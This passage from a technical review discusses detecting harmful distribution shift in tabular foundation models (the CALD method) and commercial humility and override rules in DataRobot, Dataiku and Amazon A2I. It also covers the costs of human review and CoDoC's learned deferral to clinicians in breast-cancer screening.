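The study is less reliable on smaller differences. The familiar test set for lending had only 278 rows, so an AUROC measured on it has a standard error of about 0.03. Loza and colleagues also write that every model got worse under shift, but their comparison of pretraining methods includes models that improved slightly. They list the model TabFM as pretrained on real data but describe its training tables as synthetic, which makes their comparison of real and synthetic pretraining hard to interpret.

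A serious failure can also produce only a small drop in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the cases and barely changes if all the stated probabilities become too low. Accuracy can fall much further, as it did on Covertype, where TabPFN's accuracy dropped from 90.4% on familiar records to 6.9% on shifted ones.

### Tuning the model against its own predictions

CALD needs some labelled records that the model has not seen in its support set. In the main experiments, the support set had 1,024 rows, and a separate set of 128 familiar rows with known labels served as the anchor. The new batch also had 128 rows, without labels. CALD processes a batch in four steps:

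1. It records the class that the model predicts for each row of the new batch.
2. It tunes the decoder for 50 small steps to predict the true labels of the anchor rows while contradicting the recorded predictions on the new batch.
3. It measures the loss on the anchor rows after tuning.
4. It restores the original decoder, so the tuning never affects the bank's real predictions.

The tuning minimises the sum of two losses:

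$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i}-\log q(y_i \mid x_i)}_{\text{anchor loss}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{j}\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat y_j}-\log q(c \mid x_j)}_{\text{disagreement loss}}$$

Here $q$ is the model's probability, $y_i$ is a true label in the anchor, $\hat y_j$ is a recorded prediction on the new batch and $C$ is the number of classes. The anchor has $n_a$ rows and the new batch has $n_e$. With two classes, the disagreement loss is the negative log of the probability of the class the model did not predict. If the model gives an applicant a 90% chance of repaying, this loss is −log 0.1 = 2.30. Lowering that chance to 50% reduces the loss to 0.69.

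CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss ends up unusually low, even though a low loss normally means good predictions. If the new applicants resemble the anchor borrowers, tuning the decoder to predict default for applicants it had expected to repay also worsens its predictions for similar borrowers in the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new applicants are very different, this tuning has little effect on the anchor predictions, and the anchor loss falls further.

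The change in anchor loss during one step is approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} \approx -\eta\left(\lVert g_a\rVert^2 + \langle g_a, g_e\rangle\right)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The gradients $g_a$ and $g_e$ are the directions in which the anchor loss and the disagreement loss rise fastest. Their inner product $\langle g_a, g_e\rangle$ is negative if lowering one loss raises the other. Suppose $\lVert g_a\rVert^2$ is 1, the learning rate is 0.001, the anchor loss starts at 0.400 and the gradients stay constant. If the inner product is −0.6 on a familiar batch, 50 steps lower the anchor loss by 50 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.020, to 0.380. If it is −0.1 on an unfamiliar batch, the loss falls by 0.045, to 0.355.

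CALD first runs the same procedure on 50 batches of familiar data to learn which losses are normal. It then raises an alarm if the new batch's loss is below the 5th percentile of those 50 losses.

The tuning makes CALD slower than rival detectors. On an Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor, a batch took 8.4 seconds with TabPFN and 2.8 seconds with TabICL, while none of the rivals needed more than 0.7 seconds. With 10 tuning steps instead of 50, CALD performed nearly as well on most datasets. For a bank that processes loan applications in daily batches, CALD would be fast enough with either model. A bigger drawback is that the alarm doesn't identify which of the 128 applications are unusual, so a loan officer can't use it to pick cases for review.

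### The limit on false alarms

If the new batch comes from the same distribution as the 50 reference batches, its loss is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 51 losses. The chance that it lands among the lowest few is therefore small, whatever the data look like. Nguyen and colleagues use this to limit the false-alarm rate:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{no shift}) \leq \alpha + \frac{1}{K+1}$$

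Here $\alpha$ is the chosen percentile and $K$ is the number of reference batches. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 50$, the limit is 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. The 1/51 term allows for rounding, because with 51 places in the ranking the false-alarm rate can change only in steps of about 2 percentage points.

In tests on six datasets with 240 unshifted batches each, the average false-alarm rate stayed below the 7% bound, ranging from 6.4% to 6.8% across four conditions. In one condition, the batches contained records that were correlated in time, which the proof does not allow. But the bound applies to each batch separately, so a bank that checks one batch on each of 250 working days could expect up to 17 false alarms a year. It also applies only to unshifted batches, so it does not limit alarms over benign shifts.

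### Results on 14 datasets

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 other detectors on seven tables and on seven image or text collections that other networks had converted into columns of numbers. They called a shift harmful if it lowered TabPFN's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, a cutoff derived from the sampling error on 1,280 rows. The table shows how many batches raised an alarm with CALD and with a simple score based on the model's highest class probability. All alarm thresholds came from the 5th percentile on familiar data.

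| Dataset | Shift | Accuracy change (points) | CALD with TabPFN | CALD with TabICL | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign** | | | | | |
| Adult income | Men to women | +9.4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Diabetes readmission | Emergency to planned admissions | +2.3 | 92% | 100% | 36% |
| Amazon reviews | New reviewers | −1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% |
| Credit default | University to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 24% | 45% |
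| Folktables income | Between US states | −3.1 | 2% | 58% | 47% |
| Bank marketing | Summer to autumn 2008 | −4.4 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA faces | Reversed pairing of sex and hair colour | −4.5 | 73% | 3% | 37% |
| **Harmful** | | | | | |
| CivilComments | Comments that mention identity groups | −7.4 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Camelyon17 tissue images | New hospital | −8.9 | 19% | 100% | 97% |
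| Waterbirds | Birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Newly collected test set | −12.4 | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| UCI heart disease | Cleveland to Hungary | −15.6 | 71% | 71% | 74% |
| PACS images | Photographs to artwork | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype forests | Low to high ground | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the better version chosen for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the shifted batches on six of the seven harmful shifts, but it also raised almost constant alarms on two benign shifts, diabetes readmission and bank marketing. The class-probability score detected at least 96% on the same six harmful shifts, but it raised more false alarms than the better CALD version on every benign shift except diabetes readmission.

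A bank can't pick the better version of CALD for each shift in advance, so each version's averages are a fairer guide. CALD with TabICL raised alarms on 95% of harmful batches and 43% of benign ones, compared with 95% and 55% for the class-probability score. CALD with TabPFN raised alarms on 77% and 53%, clearly worse than the class-probability score on harmful shifts and hardly better on benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that TabICL did better because its decoder is about ten times as large.

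Several competing methods detected most harmful shifts only because they flagged nearly every shift. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares the overall distribution of the model's internal descriptions, flagged every batch on five of the seven benign datasets.

Some of the shifts counted as benign may be harmful. TabPFN's accuracy was 4.4 points lower on telephone calls made to bank customers in autumn 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed. With 1,280 rows on each side of the comparison, that is more than three standard errors, so the drop is probably real. The same is true of the 4.5-point drop on CelebA. The threshold for calling a shift harmful was deliberately set high, at 4.8 points, and an alarm over a drop of 4.4 points might be welcome. The alarms on the diabetes data are harder to defend, because accuracy rose there.

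### Why inputs alone cannot reveal harm

A change in who applies for loans affects accuracy only if it changes how often the model meets cases that it gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues write the fall in accuracy as

$$\Delta = E_{\text{old}}\left[(r - 1)\,\ell\right]$$

where $r$ is how many times more common a kind of record is in the new data than in the old, and $\ell$ is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Records that the model gets right contribute nothing, however much their numbers change.

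Suppose self-employed applicants rise from 20% to 80% of the total and salaried applicants fall from 80% to 20%. The table gives two possibilities for the model's accuracy:

| Applicants | Old share | New share | Accuracy, case A | Accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 80% | 90% | 60% |
| All, old mix | | | 90% | 84% |
| All, new mix | | | 90% | 66% |

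In case A the model is equally accurate for both groups, so the shift is benign even though the mix of applicants has changed greatly. In case B the same shift lowers accuracy by 18 points. The formula gives $r$ = 0.25 for salaried applicants and $r$ = 4 for the self-employed. The fall in case B is 0.8 × (−0.75) × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.18, while in case A the two terms cancel.

The applications are the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses only applications will raise an alarm in both or in neither. With labelled past loans, the bank could calculate the model's old accuracy for each group and apply it to the new mix of groups. That works only if both groups appear often enough in the old data and the model's accuracy within each group has not changed.

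On real data, too, the size of the change in CALD's statistic is a poor guide to how much a shift harms accuracy. With TabPFN, the diabetes shift lowered the average anchor loss by 0.352 relative to familiar batches, although accuracy improved by 2.3 points. The hospital shift in Camelyon17 lowered the loss by only 0.069, although accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

### Adding the model's confidence

Nguyen and colleagues tried to filter out benign alarms with a second condition based on the model's confidence. They took the average probability that the model gives the true class on familiar data and subtracted the average probability it gives its top class on the new batch. If the model is well calibrated on both, this difference approximates the fall in accuracy. The combined detector raises an alarm only if the anchor loss is unusually low and confidence has dropped enough.

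They tested the combination with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate on 15 datasets, counting a second version of Camelyon17. These are the averages across datasets:

| Detector | Benign batches without an alarm | Harmful batches with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CALD alone | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop alone | 76% | 97% |
| Both conditions | 83% | 77% |

The second condition removed many of CALD's alarms on benign shifts and missed few additional harmful batches. However, the confidence drop alone raised fewer benign alarms than CALD and detected more harmful shifts. Also requiring a CALD alarm reduced benign alarms by another 7 points, but it reduced detection of harmful shifts by 20 points. For TabPFN, at least, these results strongly support trying the confidence drop first.

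They also raise doubts about the class-probability score in the main comparison. That score uses much the same information as the confidence drop but had more benign alarms. One possible reason is that Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the direction of the rival scores, so an unusual rise in confidence might also have counted as a warning. On the income data, where accuracy rose by 9.4 points, the class-probability score flagged every batch and the confidence drop flagged none.

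Confidence is useful only while the model's probabilities track its accuracy. If the model stayed confident as its accuracy fell, the second condition would suppress correct alarms. On the bank marketing data, confidence fell sharply while accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, so the condition removed none of CALD's alarms.

### Settings chosen with known shifts

The 7% limit on false alarms holds only if the bank fixes every setting in advance, but the main results do not meet this condition. For each dataset and model, Nguyen and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and chose the largest one at which the difference between familiar and shifted batches had stopped changing direction. That choice requires batches already known to be shifted, which a bank would not have before the first shift occurs.

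With the learning rate fixed at 0.001, the average AUROC across datasets and models was only 0.005 lower, but individual results changed much more. For CIFAR-10, AUROC fell by 0.103 with TabPFN and by 0.227 with TabICL, while for Camelyon17 with TabPFN it rose by 0.324. The test of the confidence condition also used this fixed rate. In that test, CALD with TabPFN detected every Camelyon17 and Waterbirds batch, but only 37% of PACS batches and 29% of heart disease batches. PACS had the second-largest fall in accuracy, and the confidence drop alone detected all its batches.

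There is a second gap between the theory and the experiments. A theorem states that the anchor loss will on average be lower on shifted batches if

$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma}{B}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how similar the network's descriptions of the new rows are to those of the anchor rows, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the two losses conflict on familiar batches, and $B$ is a constant that depends on the network and the data. Nguyen and colleagues estimated both sides of the condition on ten benchmarks. It failed on all ten, with the left side at least 0.49 and the right side at most 0.01.

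The theorem therefore guarantees detection only for shifts more extreme than any of these, including Covertype. The false-alarm limit does not depend on the theorem. A direct measurement also supports the basic mechanism, since the losses conflicted more strongly on familiar batches than on shifted ones in nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was heart disease, where the anchor loss was nearly the same on both kinds of batches.

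### When the outcomes change but the inputs do not

CALD cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by swapping the class labels and leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points on ten datasets, but on nine of them CALD's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift. The exception was Covertype, where the sampling method had also slightly changed the inputs.

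In the earlier example of rising interest rates, CALD would therefore stay silent until the applications themselves changed.

When only the mix of classes changed, CALD detected the shift with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets, although accuracy barely moved. A bank could therefore get an alarm just because its applicants had become more creditworthy.

### Pretraining for drift

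Another approach is to make the model itself robust to change. Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which Helli and colleagues published in 2024, learns from synthetic tables whose underlying processes change over time. If this training worked for every kind of shift, monitors like CALD would be less necessary.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this model on their datasets, again with both versions of Camelyon17. On shifted data, it was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than standard TabPFN, and 2.2 points less accurate on the harmful shifts. It improved accuracy on only two of the eight harmful shifts. One was Covertype, where accuracy rose from 6.9% to 10.6%, still too low to be useful. Accuracy fell by 8.0 points on PACS and by 7.8 on CIFAR-10. Every shift that was harmful for standard TabPFN was also harmful for this model.

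This is a hard test for a model designed for gradual change over time, because most of the datasets switch suddenly to another group, place or style of image. The drift-resilient model was also less accurate on familiar data, by 12.7 points on Covertype, so some of the difference may come from a weaker base model and not from how it handles drift. Only the bank marketing dataset was split by date, and both models classified 85.9% of its later calls correctly.

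## What DataRobot's humility rules do after a warning

CALD can warn a bank about a batch of applications, but the bank still has to decide what to do next. Since 2020, customers of DataRobot, which sells an AutoML platform, have been able to write "humility rules" for a model in use. Each rule sets what triggers a warning and what action follows. The software checks every prediction as the model makes it, so a warning applies to a single application.

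### Three triggers and three actions

The company's current documentation, DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, lists three triggers. One of them works in opposite ways for numbers and for classes:

| Trigger | When it fires | Where automatic thresholds come from |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain prediction (number) | The predicted value is outside the bounds | Rows held out from training |
| Uncertain prediction (two classes) | The predicted probability is inside the bounds | Rows held out from training |
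| Outlying input | The value in one chosen numeric column is outside the bounds | Training data |
| Low observation region | The value in one chosen category column is not on a list | None: the customer writes the list |

A rule for predicted numbers fires outside its bounds because extreme numbers are suspicious, while a rule for probabilities fires inside its bounds because the doubtful probabilities are in the middle. The two are easy to mix up. In an older version of DataRobot's *Set up humility rules*, an example with a predicted number has a prediction of 50 firing two rules, with bounds of 1 to 55 and 45 to 60. Neither rule should fire, because 50 is inside both ranges.

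A customer can attach any of three actions to any trigger, according to DataRobot's *Delivering Trusted AI with Humility Rules* (2020). "Override prediction" replaces the model's output with a fixed value, such as a class label or the mean, minimum or maximum that DataRobot supplies. "Throw error" returns an error message. "No operation" records the event and leaves the prediction unchanged.

DataRobot's *Make predictions with the API* shows what the customer's software receives. In one example, a model predicts 122.8 and a rule replaces it with 5220. The response gives 5220 as the prediction, keeps 122.8 in a separate field and adds an entry named "humility" that identifies the rule. A program that reads only the prediction field would use 5220 without any sign of the change.

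### When two rules fire on one prediction

DataRobot's documentation gives the example of a model that predicts a number and has two uncertain-prediction rules. Rule 1 has bounds of 1 and 50 and overrides the prediction with 55. Rule 2 has bounds of 45 and 50 and overrides it with 66. A prediction of 100 is outside both ranges, so it triggers both rules. DataRobot applies the first rule in the list that changes the value, so the result is 55.

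In a second version, Rule 2 returns an error. An error takes priority over every override, wherever it stands in the list, so a prediction of 100 now produces an error. The table adds two more predictions, worked out from the same rules:

| Model's prediction | Rules that fire | Result if Rule 2 overrides | Result if Rule 2 returns an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | None | 47 | 47 |
| 40 | Rule 2 | 66 | Error |
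| 100 | Both | 55 | Error |

The override of 55 is outside both rules' bounds. DataRobot evidently chose the numbers to illustrate the order of the rules, but the example also shows that an override need not be more plausible than the value it replaces.

*Introducing DataRobot Humble AI* (DataRobot, 2020) suggests overriding doubtful predictions with a "safe" value that carries the least risk. Whether a value is safe depends on the case. If a model values a 2.8 million dollar mansion at 3 million and a rule replaces that prediction with the average house price of 400,000 dollars, the error grows from 200,000 dollars to 2.4 million. A bank might override every default probability between 40% and 60% with "will default". If the probabilities are well calibrated, about half of the applicants the bank rejects under this rule would have repaid.

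### What the triggers measure

The uncertain-prediction trigger compares the model's output with two fixed numbers. Despite its name, it does not measure the model's lack of knowledge. In the AutoDEUQ example, the five networks' average prediction rose only from 10 to 11 when they disagreed more. A humility rule with bounds of 5 and 20 would flag neither average.

An unfamiliar input can produce an ordinary output. A random forest predicts averages of past outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes however strange the input is. In a two-class model, a 50% probability of default fires the trigger whether the bank has thousands of similar borrowers, half of whom defaulted, or almost no similar borrowers. If the model gives an unfamiliar applicant a 3% chance of default, the trigger doesn't fire.

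The other two triggers do examine the inputs, but each rule checks only one column. A bank might have one rule that flags ages outside 18 to 80 and another that flags more than 50 years of employment. An applicant aged 25 with 40 years of employment passes both, although the combination is impossible. A statistical novelty detector that uses both columns together could catch it. If age has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 12, employment has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 11, and their correlation is 0.9, this applicant's Mahalanobis distance from the average is 7.8, compared with 2.5 if the columns were uncorrelated.

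The low-observation trigger compares a value with a list the customer typed in, so it doesn't count observations either. "Self-employed" will be on the bank's list, and 24 is an ordinary age, so a self-employed applicant of 24 passes even if the bank has lent to only six such people. The trigger is more useful for new categories. If the list contains every employment type in the training data, an application with a new type fires the rule. The 2020 launch post instead described the list as values the customer considers unexpected. Such a list would catch a new category only if someone had anticipated it.

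A model can have at most 10 humility rules, so a table with 30 columns will have columns that no rule checks. Adding rules can also flag more ordinary applications. If each of 10 independent rules fired on 1% of these applications, together they would flag 9.6%. The uncertain-prediction trigger isn't available for models with more than two classes.

### New products and other new series

DataRobot has a separate rule for models that forecast many related series at once, such as the weekly sales of every product in a shop. The "new series" trigger fires when a series was not in the training data and the data supplied for the forecast contain too little of its history for an accurate prediction, as can happen with a newly launched product. Because this trigger responds directly to missing data, it is closer to a measure of epistemic uncertainty than the uncertain-prediction trigger is.

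The customer can have DataRobot leave the forecast unchanged, return an error, or replace the forecast with a fixed value. DataRobot can also substitute the average over all series when the forecast is a number, or the most common class when there are two classes. If a shop's products sell 200 units a week on average, using the average would give a new brand of milk and a new watch the same forecast of 200. The customer can also have the series passed to a second model built for series with little or no history. This is probably the best choice where such a model exists, since it may be able to use other columns, such as the price.

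DataRobot disables the new-series rule if the customer replaces the main model with one from a different project. According to the older documentation, a time-series model can have only one humility rule, so a shop that uses its one rule for new products cannot add another for extreme forecasts.

### Rules that only record

DataRobot recommends two rules for customers who don't want to write their own. One flags uncertain predictions, and the other flags outlying values in the numeric column that most affects the model's predictions. DataRobot calculates the bounds for both rules and sets their action to "no operation". If a customer accepts the rules as they are, DataRobot records the flagged predictions but does not alter them.

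Recording when a rule fires is a sensible first step, because it shows how often the rule would interfere. DataRobot's *Humility* describes a dashboard that plots how many times the rules fired in each period. *Humility* also recommends retraining models whose uncertain predictions repeatedly trigger rules. Retraining can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty, and the trigger doesn't distinguish between the two.

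A count of warnings can't show whether the flagged predictions were wrong. For that, the bank has to wait for the outcomes and compare. These figures are invented:

| Predictions | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 970 | 10% |

Flagged predictions are wrong three times as often as unflagged ones, but the rules flag only 90 of the 1,060 errors, or 8.5%. A bank that relied on the rules to find errors would miss the other 970.

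There appears to be no published independent evaluation of DataRobot's humility rules, or of similar rules in other commercial products. DataRobot claimed in its launch post that the rules make it easier to trust a model and get more value from it, but reported no test. Its documentation describes the rules in enough detail to judge their logic, but it is not known how many errors they prevent or how many good predictions they spoil.

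### The missing step to a person

None of the documented actions sends a case to a person, although DataRobot has often described humility as a way to involve people. Ted Kwartler, the company's vice president of Trusted AI, told VentureBeat that there is a middle range of probabilities in which "a human has to go review it". DataRobot's *Humility as a Dimension of Trusted AI* lists alerting a human operator as a possible intervention. DataRobot's *The Feedback Loop* (2020) argues that people should be able to intervene in an individual prediction, then lists the same three actions as the documentation.

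The platform's alerts don't report individual cases that trigger a humility rule. According to DataRobot's *Configure notifications*, they cover the health, data drift, accuracy and fairness of a whole model, and they are off by default. DataRobot's *Webhook event payloads* lists ten deployed-model events that can trigger a message to other software, and a humility rule firing isn't one of them. Errors from humility rules count towards a model's data error rate, so a large number of them might set off a health alert, but that alert would be about the model rather than a particular applicant.

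A bank can build the review step itself. Its loan software would check each response for the "humility" entry and, when a rule has fired, withhold the automatic decision and put the application in a loan officer's queue. The "no operation" action suits this best because the officer can then see both the model's prediction and the warning. The bank also has to decide who reviews the queue, how quickly, and what happens to applications not reviewed by the deadline.

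### Dataiku's overrides

Dataiku, another commercial platform for building models, has a similar feature. Its rules, described in *Prediction Overrides*, can use the original columns, the width of a prediction interval or the uncertainty of a classification. A formula can combine columns, so a bank could flag anyone whose years of employment exceed their age minus 14. That rule would catch the 25-year-old whom DataRobot's separate checks missed.

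A Dataiku rule either assigns a fixed class or clips a predicted number to a set range. Clipping changes an out-of-range prediction less than replacing it with a fixed value does. With an upper limit of 50, predictions of 50 and 51 both become 50. A DataRobot rule with the same limit that overrides with a mean of 25 would leave 50 unchanged but lower 51 to 25. Dataiku applies only the first rule that matches a row and keeps the model's original result in an extra column.

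Dataiku also calculates the model's accuracy after applying the overrides, so customers can check whether a rule helps before they put the model into use, though only for the kinds of case in the test data. Dataiku ignores the overrides when it searches for good model settings. Overrides also don't work with time-series forecasts or with ensembles, which many AutoML systems tend to select. As with DataRobot, no outcome passes the case to a person. The "extra layer of human control" that Dataiku describes comes from people writing the rules before any particular applicant appears.

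### Amazon's human-review service

Amazon Augmented AI, or A2I, was built for human review, the step that both products leave out. According to *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division, AWS, the service sends low-confidence predictions to human reviewers and manages their work. The reviewers can be the customer's own employees, a vendor's staff or workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

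For two of Amazon's own products, one that reads documents and one that analyses images, the customer only has to set a confidence threshold. A bank with its own loan model must write the code that decides which applications to send for review, because the built-in conditions are disabled for custom tasks. AWS's *Use Cases and Examples Using Amazon A2I* includes an example with data in tables, but the customer's software has to start each review.

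A2I can also send a random percentage of all predictions for review, as AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition* explains for image moderation. Random checks can find mistakes made with high confidence, which a confidence threshold would not send for review. Unless the sample is large, they give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 2% of confident predictions are wrong, a sample of 500 of them will contain about 10 mistakes, and the estimated error rate will have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points.

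AWS closed A2I to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reports that Mechanical Turk and SageMaker Ground Truth, a service for labelling data, closed to new customers on the same day. A bank that starts now would have to use another provider or build its own queue.

### When a review is worth its cost

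Suppose that a wrong decision costs $C_e$, a review costs $C_r$, and the reviewer is always right. A review of a case with error probability $p$ saves $p\,C_e$ on average, so it pays when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI* gives prices for the formula. In one example, a company sends 200,000 document pages a month to Mechanical Turk and has three people read each page. It pays AWS $5,000 and the reviewers $7,200, or 6.1 cents a page. If a wrong entry costs $2 to fix later, a review saves money when the chance of an error is above about 3% (0.061/2).

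Real reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. If they correct a share $c$ of the model's errors and spoil a share $w$ of its correct answers, a review pays when

$$\left[p\,c - (1-p)\,w\right]C_e > C_r \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C_r/C_e + w}{c + w}$$

If reviewers correct 80% of errors but make 2% of correct answers wrong, the document company's threshold doubles to about 6%, so the reviewers' mistakes raise it as much as their pay does.

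The calculation changes again when the two kinds of error have different costs. Consider a bank whose model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Letting a fraud through costs 500 dollars, blocking a genuine payment costs 50, and a phone call that settles the matter costs 5. The table gives the average cost of each choice in dollars:

| Probability of fraud | Let through | Block | Call | Saving from a call |
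|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.50 | 49.75 | 5 | None |
| 5% | 25 | 47.50 | 5 | 20 |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 40 |
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 95% | 475 | 2.50 | 5 | None |

A call saves money when the probability is between 1% and 90%. The bank could enter these bounds in an uncertain-prediction rule in DataRobot and have its own software queue the flagged payments for calls. Calls save the most on payments near 10%, where letting the payment through and blocking it are both expensive. A band of 40% to 60% would miss these payments. If staff can make only a few calls a day, they should start with the payments near 10%.

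The bounds work only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If the model gives a new type of fraud a probability of 0.2%, the payment would go through without a call. The bank also needs to know how often its staff are right, and on which payments. It can estimate this only from cases staff have already checked. Deferral rules that are learned from data use the same kind of records.

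## How CoDoC decides when a clinician should decide

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) learns from past cases which medical images a diagnostic model should leave to a clinician. For each past case, it needs only the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested CoDoC on screening records for breast cancer and tuberculosis. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. The study did not use AutoML, but CoDoC doesn't depend on how the model was built, so it could probably work with an AutoML model too.

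To use CoDoC, a bank would need three things for each past applicant: the default probability its model gave, a loan officer's own decision and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The repayment records are the hardest to get, because applicants the bank turned down never had a chance to repay. Cancer screening programmes have less of this problem, because most cancers they miss are found later.

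### Why the most doubtful case may be the wrong one to hand over

Handing over the cases on which the model is least confident helps only if people do better on them, and a blurred image may defeat the clinician as well as the model. Pearson (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, credits Madras and colleagues with the framework that addresses this, called learning to defer. It counts the person's errors as well as the model's. A common form of the objective is

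$$\min_{f,\,d}\; E\Big[(1-d(x))\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y] + d(x)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] + c\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $h(x)$ the person's answer and $y$ the truth. The system defers when $d(x) = 1$, and $c$ is the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. For a fixed model, the best rule is to defer whenever

$$P(h \neq y \mid x) + c < P(f \neq y \mid x)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 invented cases with $c = 0$. The score is the model's probability of disease.

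| Score | Cases | Model's error rate | Clinician's error rate | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 700 | 2% | 5% | Model |
| 20–40% | 120 | 30% | 10% | Clinician |
| 40–60% | 60 | 45% | 50% | Model |
| 60–80% | 80 | 30% | 15% | Clinician |
| 80–100% | 40 | 5% | 10% | Model |

The model alone makes 103 errors, and the clinician alone makes 93. If the clinician reads only the 200 cases in the two bands where clinicians do better, the total drops to 67. A rule based on confidence would hand over the middle band first, which adds three errors. If the clinician reads every case between 20% and 80%, the workload rises to 260 cases and 70 errors remain.

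A deferral rule can still make good use of the model's uncertainty. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added it to a learning-to-defer system that diagnosed fluid around the lungs. The system then deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score of 0.96.

### Learning the bands

Many learning-to-defer methods train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together. A hospital usually can't do that, because regulators or the manufacturer may require the model to stay as it is. CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and uses only its score to decide when to defer. DataRobot's humility rules also compare a score with fixed bounds, but CoDoC learns its bounds from the records of both the model and the clinicians.

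In screening, the two kinds of error matter differently. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. CoDoC maximises a weighted sum, $\lambda \times$ sensitivity $+\ (1-\lambda) \times$ specificity, where the hospital chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. From this objective one can work out how much is gained by deferring cases with a score of $z$:

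$$A(z) = \begin{cases} \lambda\, p(z, + \mid \text{ill}) - (1-\lambda)\, p(z, + \mid \text{well}) & \text{if the model clears the case} \\ (1-\lambda)\, p(z, - \mid \text{well}) - \lambda\, p(z, - \mid \text{ill}) & \text{if the model flags it} \end{cases}$$

The plus sign means the clinician flags the case, and the minus sign means the clinician clears it. So $p(z, + \mid \text{ill})$ measures how common it is for people with the disease to have a score of $z$ and be flagged by the clinician. CoDoC defers to the clinician wherever $A(z)$ is above zero.

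Suppose the model clears every woman in a band. The women in it whose cancers the clinician would catch make up 4% of all women with cancer, and the healthy women in it whom the clinician would wrongly flag make up 1% of all healthy women. With $\lambda = 0.5$, deferring the band to the clinician adds 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points to the objective. Among 10,000 women, 160 of whom have cancer, that means about 6 more cancers found and 98 more false alarms. Whether this is a good exchange is a medical judgement, which the hospital expresses through its choice of $\lambda$.

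CoDoC has to estimate these four distributions from limited data. An older method, threshold search, picks the limits that work best on past cases. Suppose the clinician corrected the model on two cases, with scores of 0.31 and 0.35, and the nearest cases on which only the model was right scored 0.22 and 0.44. Any lower limit between 0.22 and 0.31 works equally well on the past cases, as does any upper limit between 0.35 and 0.44. CoDoC avoids these ties with kernel density estimation, which replaces each past case with a small smooth bump and adds the bumps together. The smoothed $A(z)$ crosses zero at specific scores, which become the limits of the band. CoDoC uses a separate validation set to choose how much to smooth.

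With plenty of past cases, the two methods gave nearly identical results. Smoothing helped on a dataset from New York University (NYU), where the cases used to learn the bands included only 26 cancers.

### Tests on mammograms and chest X-rays

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women, taken at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. Doctors found breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. Two readers normally examine each British mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with the first reader and with the final decision of this double reading. They also tested it at a US community screening centre, on patients unlike those the model had learned from, and at NYU with a model from other developers. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, in per cent.

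| Test | Clinicians | Model alone | CoDoC, aiming for sensitivity | CoDoC, aiming for specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, defers to first reader | 62.7 / 92.8 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 72.6 / 91.8 | 64.4 / 96.5 |
| England, defers to double reading | 67.6 / 96.1 | 64.9 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 95.1 | 68.3 / 96.9 |
| US community centre | 50.0 / 88.0 | 48.3 / 86.3 | 56.9 / 87.5 | 50.0 / 91.2 |
| NYU, second model | 96.7 / 84.5 | 86.7 / 70.0 | none | 96.7 / 90.9 |

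CoDoC performed best in double reading when set to favor specificity. It matched or slightly outperformed the clinicians on both measures and cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the rates in the table, 3.9% and 3.1%, give about 20%.

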